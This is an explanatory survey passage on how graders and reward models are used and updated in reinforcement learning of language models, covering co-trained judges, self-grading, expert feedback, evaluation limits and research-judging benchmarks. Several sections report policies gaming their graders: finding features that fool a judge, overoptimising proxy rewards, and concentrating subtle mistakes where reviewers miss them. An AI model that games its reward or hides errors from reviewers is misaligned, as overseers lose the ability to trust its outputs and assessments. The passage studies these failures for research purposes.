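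The judge improved most on difficult comparisons. On RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, its average accuracy rose only from 92.6% to 94.0%, but its accuracy on hard pairs, where the better answer is plainer than the worse one, rose from 85.1% to 89.9%. Accuracy on easy pairs, where the better answer also looks more polished, fell from 97.4% to 96.7%. The judge had become less influenced by style, which matters in training because a policy can learn to polish its answers without improving them.

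### Moving targets, shared errors and computing cost

Updating the grader changes the policy's target. In the grant-writing experiment, the policy repeatedly found features that fooled the judge, the judge learned to recognise them, and the policy moved on to others. This process can improve both models, but if the judge forgets an old trick while learning to recognise a new one, the policy can return to the old one. The policy's success at fooling other models rose and fell throughout the run.

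Bou and colleagues used three measures against this. They skipped updates when the judge was already very good at spotting the policy's work, since a judge that gives every answer a score near zero provides little signal. They mixed old outputs into the judge's training data. And they scored answers with a running average of the judge's weights,

$$\bar\phi \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\bar\phi + \tau\,\phi,$$

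where $\phi$ is the version in training and $\bar\phi$ the version that gives rewards. If $\tau$ is 0.1 and the training version jumps to a new setting and stays there, the reward version covers about 65% of the distance in ten updates. A smaller $\tau$ gives a steadier reward but leaves each newly discovered trick profitable for longer.

Updating the grader also makes the reward curve harder to read. A rising average could mean that the policy has improved or that the grader has become more lenient, and a falling average could mean that the policy has worsened or that the grader has become stricter. VeriFine therefore needs an evaluator that never changes.

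Errors that the grader and policy share are harder to detect, because the two models agree. The risk is greatest when they start from the same weights. DeepSeekMath-V2's policy starts from the verifier's weights in every round. *URPO* (2025) trains a single model as both policy and grader, on a mixture of problems with checkable answers, open-ended instructions and preference data. The checkable problems and preferences bring in outside information, but they may not cover a misconception that appears only in open-ended answers. The model could then make a mistake as policy and approve it as grader. When a model grades itself with no outside information, there is no external check on such mistakes.

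Training the judge can also take more compute than training the policy. Whitehouse and colleagues used 128 high-end graphics processors to train their judge and 64 to train the much smaller policy. The grant-writing judge had seven times as many parameters as the policy it trained. Developers can discard the judge after training, so it doesn't slow the finished policy. They can also reduce the extra compute considerably by using a small copy of a large judge, as in VeriFine, or a critic that picks out a single point to check.

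### The case for freezing the grader

A frozen grader avoids most of these problems. The policy's target stays fixed, scores from different stages of training mean the same thing, and an audit still describes the grader in use, though the policy's outputs can still drift away from those the auditors saw. Updating an exact checker has no benefit, and updating a learned judge may have little benefit in a short run. In *J-Zero*, freezing the judge made almost no difference for the first three rounds.

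*Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) freezes the grader for efficiency and a steadier reward. For example, the policy might describe a molecule in words. A frozen copy of the same model then calculates how probable the original molecule is given that description, and this probability determines the reward. The original molecule supplies the outside information. If both copies learned at the same time, they could settle on a private code that reconstructs molecules perfectly but means nothing to a chemist. With a frozen copy, the policy has to write descriptions that the existing model can already interpret. After this phase, the roles swap, and the improved model helps train the reverse task.

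Most of the co-trained systems also keep the grader fixed for long stretches, so in practice the choice is about how often to update it:

| System | Source of new information | How long the grader stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Whitehouse and colleagues | A larger model's labels | All of the policy's training |
| Zhou and colleagues | Experts, on selected cases | One full policy run, 2,700 steps |
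| Shao and colleagues | Experts, then repeated checking | The policy's phase of each round |
| Chu and colleagues | How each answer was made | 15 policy steps |
| Wu and colleagues | An external validator | One round |
| Bou and colleagues | Reference answers | Only while updates are skipped |

VeriFine's design combines some of the benefits of both approaches. Each new policy started from the original model, so the best one trained against a single frozen judge throughout. The earlier policies mainly served to expose the judge's weaknesses. Starting again requires a full training run each time, but the new policy doesn't inherit tricks that an earlier one learned from a worse judge. It may still find new ones, so the repaired judge also needs checking on the new policy's outputs.

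## When no better grader can be had

Co-training needs a source of labels more reliable than the grader. Some tasks have no such source, or only one too expensive to use often. No program can check whether a research plan is worth pursuing, and experienced researchers disagree about it. Long stories and policy advice raise the same problem. Developers can let the model being trained grade its own work, ration experts' time, or train on tasks that have a reliable grader and hope the skill carries over.

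### Voting among the policy's own answers

The simplest kind of self-grading uses a vote instead of a judge. The policy answers a question several times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. Accuracy can rise at first because a policy's most common answer is usually right more often than a single random attempt. Training makes the policy give that answer more often, until a single attempt is as accurate as a vote was at the start.

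Suppose the policy trains on 100 questions of three kinds, with groups large enough that the vote always picks its most common answer:

| Questions | Right at first | Most common wrong answer at first | Right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | 15% | 100% |
| 30 | 30% | 45% | 0% |
| 10 | 5% | 50% | 0% |

Average accuracy rises from 51.5% to 60%, while the average reward rises from about 0.6 to 1. But after training the policy solves none of the questions in the second row, though before training it would have solved almost all of them with 16 attempts at each. The vote rejects every right answer to those questions and accepts the most common mistake, so Youden's index on them is about −0.64.

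Once the policy gives the same answer to a question every time, all the rewards in the group are equal and the update is zero. If each question had its own parameters, training would stop there. But a language model uses the same weights for every question, and the vote rewards agreement however it comes about. A policy that answered "7" to every question would be wrong on nearly all of them, yet get the same reward as one that was always right. A long run can therefore move from sharpening to collapse without any drop in reward.

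Freezing the vote closes off that route. Yue and Vance did this by taking their votes from the untrained policy. With their threshold of 20 matching answers in 32, the grader would usually accept the right answers in the first row and reject everything in the other two rows. But a frozen vote can't reward right answers to questions that the untrained policy usually gets wrong.

### Scoring its own writing

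A story has no final answer to count, so a policy that grades its own stories has to act as a judge. This can fail badly, as it did in Zhou's maths experiment, where the judge's approval rose but accuracy didn't.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested self-grading on two tasks without answer keys. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned first experiments for research projects on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Each model also graded its own work. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, stood in for human experts.

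To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. With around 100,000 graded samples, the scores rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Self-grading raised them by about 3 points for stories (8% of the gain from expert scores) and 7 for research plans (39%). Overoptimisation set in within a few hundred steps. Even these figures overstate the gains from self-grading, because the researchers used the expert's scores to choose which version of the policy to keep.

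They also give an approximate condition for a weak grader to help. If each output's probability changes in proportion to its advantage, one training step changes the expert's average score by about

$$\Delta \bar R_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is the advantage calculated from the weak grader's scores. The change is positive if, among answers to the same prompt, the grader tends to favor the ones the expert prefers. Both self-graders met this condition before training.

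The correlation between the two sets of advantages fell during training, and it fell faster for graders that were easier to exploit. Developers can use the correlation as a warning sign, but measuring it well takes about 1,000 expert-graded samples. It can also miss problems, because in some later stages of training the expert's scores fell while the correlation was still positive.

### Rationing expert feedback

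Ye and Benton's main proposal is to collect expert feedback only when the proxy grader stops being useful. The policy trains against the proxy reward until the expert's scores start to fall. Training then stops, the expert writes feedback on new outputs, and the researchers update the grader before continuing. Stopping promptly matters because Ye and Benton found overoptimisation hard to reverse.

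They tried two ways of passing the feedback to the grader. One was to put it in the grader's prompt, most successfully as a written rubric. The other was to fine-tune the grader on the expert's written assessments. The table gives the share of the possible gain that each method achieved, and how many fewer expert samples it used than direct training on the expert's scores:

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
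|---|---|---|
| Self-grading, no feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Feedback in the grader's prompt | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, less data | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, more data | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Most of the benefit from rubrics came in the first round, and for research plans they were no better than plain self-grading. Fine-tuning worked much better and made the graders robust enough that the researchers could update them at fixed intervals instead of waiting for the expert's scores to fall.

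The expert's comments were more useful than the scores for training graders. A grader trained to predict only the scores, on as much data as the larger fine-tuning run, was overoptimised within 200 steps of every update. Graders trained on the comments alone did as well as those trained on both. Similarly, Liu, Yu and colleagues found that judges trained on a stronger judge's reasoning held up better than judges trained only on its scores.

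Ye and Benton tried showing the expert outputs on which the grader was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert, but the resulting prompts were no better than prompts built from random samples. A prompt holds only five to ten examples, though, so careful selection might still help with fine-tuning.

Even with these savings, expert grading takes a lot of time. The least demanding fine-tuning run began with 3,000 expert assessments and added 1,500 at each update. At ten minutes each, the first 3,000 would take a human expert 500 hours. A large company could pay for that for an important skill, but it would be hard to arrange in a field with only a dozen qualified people.

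The experts here were also more capable than the policies, so the results apply when a better judge exists but is expensive. They don't show what to do when there is none. "100%" means matching the best score reached by a model trained on the expert's own scores, up to a cutoff that the researchers chose by hand because longer training made the outputs repetitive. Each method had only one or two runs.

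### How far a judge can stretch expert labels

Even a developer who trains against a cheap judge has to find out whether the policy is really improving. One option is to let the judge grade thousands of outputs, have experts grade a small sample of them, and use the sample to correct the judge's bias. If the judge grades $N$ outputs and the experts grade $n$ others that the judge has also graded, the estimate is

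$$\text{judge's average over } N \;+\; \text{average of (expert} - \text{judge) over } n.$$

This is right on average however bad the judge is. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels such methods can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones, the best possible method still needs at least a share $1-\rho^2$ of the labels that experts would need on their own. For pass-or-fail grades,

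$$\rho^2 = \frac{c(1-c)J^2}{q(1-q)},$$

where $c$ is the share of outputs that are right, $q$ the share that the judge accepts and $J$ Youden's index.

Their main theorem shows that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test gets the task right. Such a judge can at most halve the number of expert labels needed, even if it grades millions of outputs for free.

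The saving is often much smaller. Suppose the policy is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 85% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. The judge is then also right 80% of the time, but $\rho^2$ is only about 0.18. A hundred expert labels with the judge's help are worth about 122 without it. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, Dorner and colleagues rarely saw savings of more than half, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

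Grading without experts can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks models by its own answers. One model gets those 80 right plus 10 more, and another gets them right plus 15 more. The judge gives the first model 90 and the second 85, because it marks each additional right answer as wrong. A policy rewarded by that judge would lose marks for learning to answer any of the other 20 questions correctly.

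The theorem covers tasks where judging is about as hard as doing, so it doesn't rule out larger savings where judging is much easier. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, for instance, the limit on the saving rises from twofold to fourfold. The theorem also applies to measuring a model's average score, not to training the model, so it doesn't conflict with Ye and Benton's tenfold saving.

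The lack of a better grader makes overoptimisation harder to catch. If a policy's true pass rate is about 60%, an estimate from 100 expert labels has a standard error of 4.9 points. The largest reduction possible under the theorem would bring this to 3.5 points, so a fall of two or three points could still go unnoticed for several checks.

### How well models judge research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and the model has to pick the proposal in each pair that a researcher preferred.

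Getting usable labels was difficult. Before the discussions, researchers who had assessed the same proposals agreed 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't help, and overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% only for the 65 of 353 judgments that the researcher had made with strong confidence after discussion. The test therefore uses only such judgments, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. On these, Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time.

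The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the best of 19 such models would score around 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did better than chance. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and rose similarly when it scored the proposals one at a time.

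Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, partly because Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

A weak judge can still train a good policy if its errors are random, but these models' errors are systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. A policy trained against such a judge would probably learn to echo the question, whether or not the research was good.

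The labels are limited too, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them, as in the yes-or-no example.

Later events can provide a test that doesn't depend on reviewers. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but fell far behind human researchers on concrete approaches. Using this comparison as a reward would mean waiting a year for each grade. It would also reward models for predicting what researchers do, which isn't always what they should do.

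### Mistakes that reviewers miss

A paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, explains why weak review is dangerous in research on keeping advanced AI safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues consider a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of that research. They argue that the plan could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone.

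Their first reason is that training concentrates mistakes where reviewers are least likely to find them. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of ordinary mistakes and 10% of subtle ones. Before training, 100 reports contain 95 ordinary mistakes and 5 subtle ones, so reviewers catch 86 and miss 14. Training penalizes the mistakes that reviewers catch. If it cuts ordinary mistakes to 5 but lets subtle ones rise to 20, reviewers catch only 6 or 7, which makes the reports look far better, but miss 18 or 19.

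Bowkis and colleagues add that agents' mistakes may not resemble the human ones that reviewers have learned to look for, and that some AI-written arguments may be too hard for people to evaluate. The mistakes may also be correlated, because agents share weights and training data. If ten analyses each have an independent 10% chance of missing a danger, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion, but if they share a blind spot, it is one in ten. Someone who counted ten favorable analyses as ten separate pieces of evidence would then be far too confident, even if nearly every analysis was correct.

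The argument includes no estimate of how often this would happen. It fits the experiments in which policies learned to write wrong answers that a judge found more convincing, but the judges in those experiments were models. People with time to investigate might catch more wrong answers.

One response is to help the reviewers. In his 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike described two attempts from his time at OpenAI. In the first, his team trained a model to point out bugs that people had deliberately inserted into code. The model got better at finding such bugs, but when people used it to judge programs that a model had written, their accuracy improved too little to rule out chance.

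The second attempt trained the policy to write solutions that are easier to check. One model was trained to convince a small verifier of right answers to grade-school maths problems, and another to convince it of wrong ones, while the verifier learned to tell them apart. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became faster and more accurate as this training went on, whereas they became less accurate during ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers. However, as Leike acknowledged, the more readable policy solved far fewer problems than it could have.

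### Carry-over from tasks with good graders

The other main response is to train on tasks that have a reliable grader and rely on the policy to generalise. A model that has learned to reason carefully about proofs and experiments, where mistakes reduce its reward, might also reason carefully about which research is worth doing. Bowkis and colleagues name such generalisation and better oversight as the two leading candidates for making agents reliable on tasks that people can't supervise well. This approach avoids training against a poor grader, but without a good one people can't easily confirm that it has worked.

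In early weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI, strong models clearly outperformed their weak supervisors on other language tasks, but barely did so at predicting which answers people prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that training on human feedback won't scale once models are smarter than the people giving it. But the experiments tested whether a model trained on weak labels can outperform its supervisor on a single task, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a skill carries over from one task to another.

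More recent benchmarks allow a rough comparison between the parts of research that have a measurable score and the parts that don't. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model chose the experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the final result determined the score. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing power, although the estimate is uncertain (a multiplier of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). By this measure, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

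*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist and found a similar split. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

If skill carried over easily, models that have become this good at designing experiments should also have become better at judging proposals. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, despite leading on general tests of AI agents. This is evidence against strong automatic carry-over, but it is not decisive. TASTE is small enough that it could miss moderate progress, some of its labels may be wrong, and none of these benchmarks isolates the effect of training on gradable tasks.

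A more direct test would be to train a policy only on gradable tasks, then measure it on a task whose labels the researchers have but keep out of training. Leike suggests getting such labels without a better judge by inserting a serious flaw into an answer of unknown quality. The altered version is almost certainly worse than the original, so a model with good judgment should prefer the original. The difficulty is making inserted flaws resemble natural ones, since a model could otherwise learn to recognise signs of tampering.

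Developers can also divide the work between AI systems and people. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) proposes giving AI systems the parts of safety research that produce a number anyone can verify, such as making a model more resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. People would still choose which numbers matter and interpret surprising results. This keeps the decisions that are hardest to grade away from a weak grader, but the pace of the research then depends on a small group of people. Some important questions, such as whether a safety technique will still work on a more capable model, are also hard to turn into a number.
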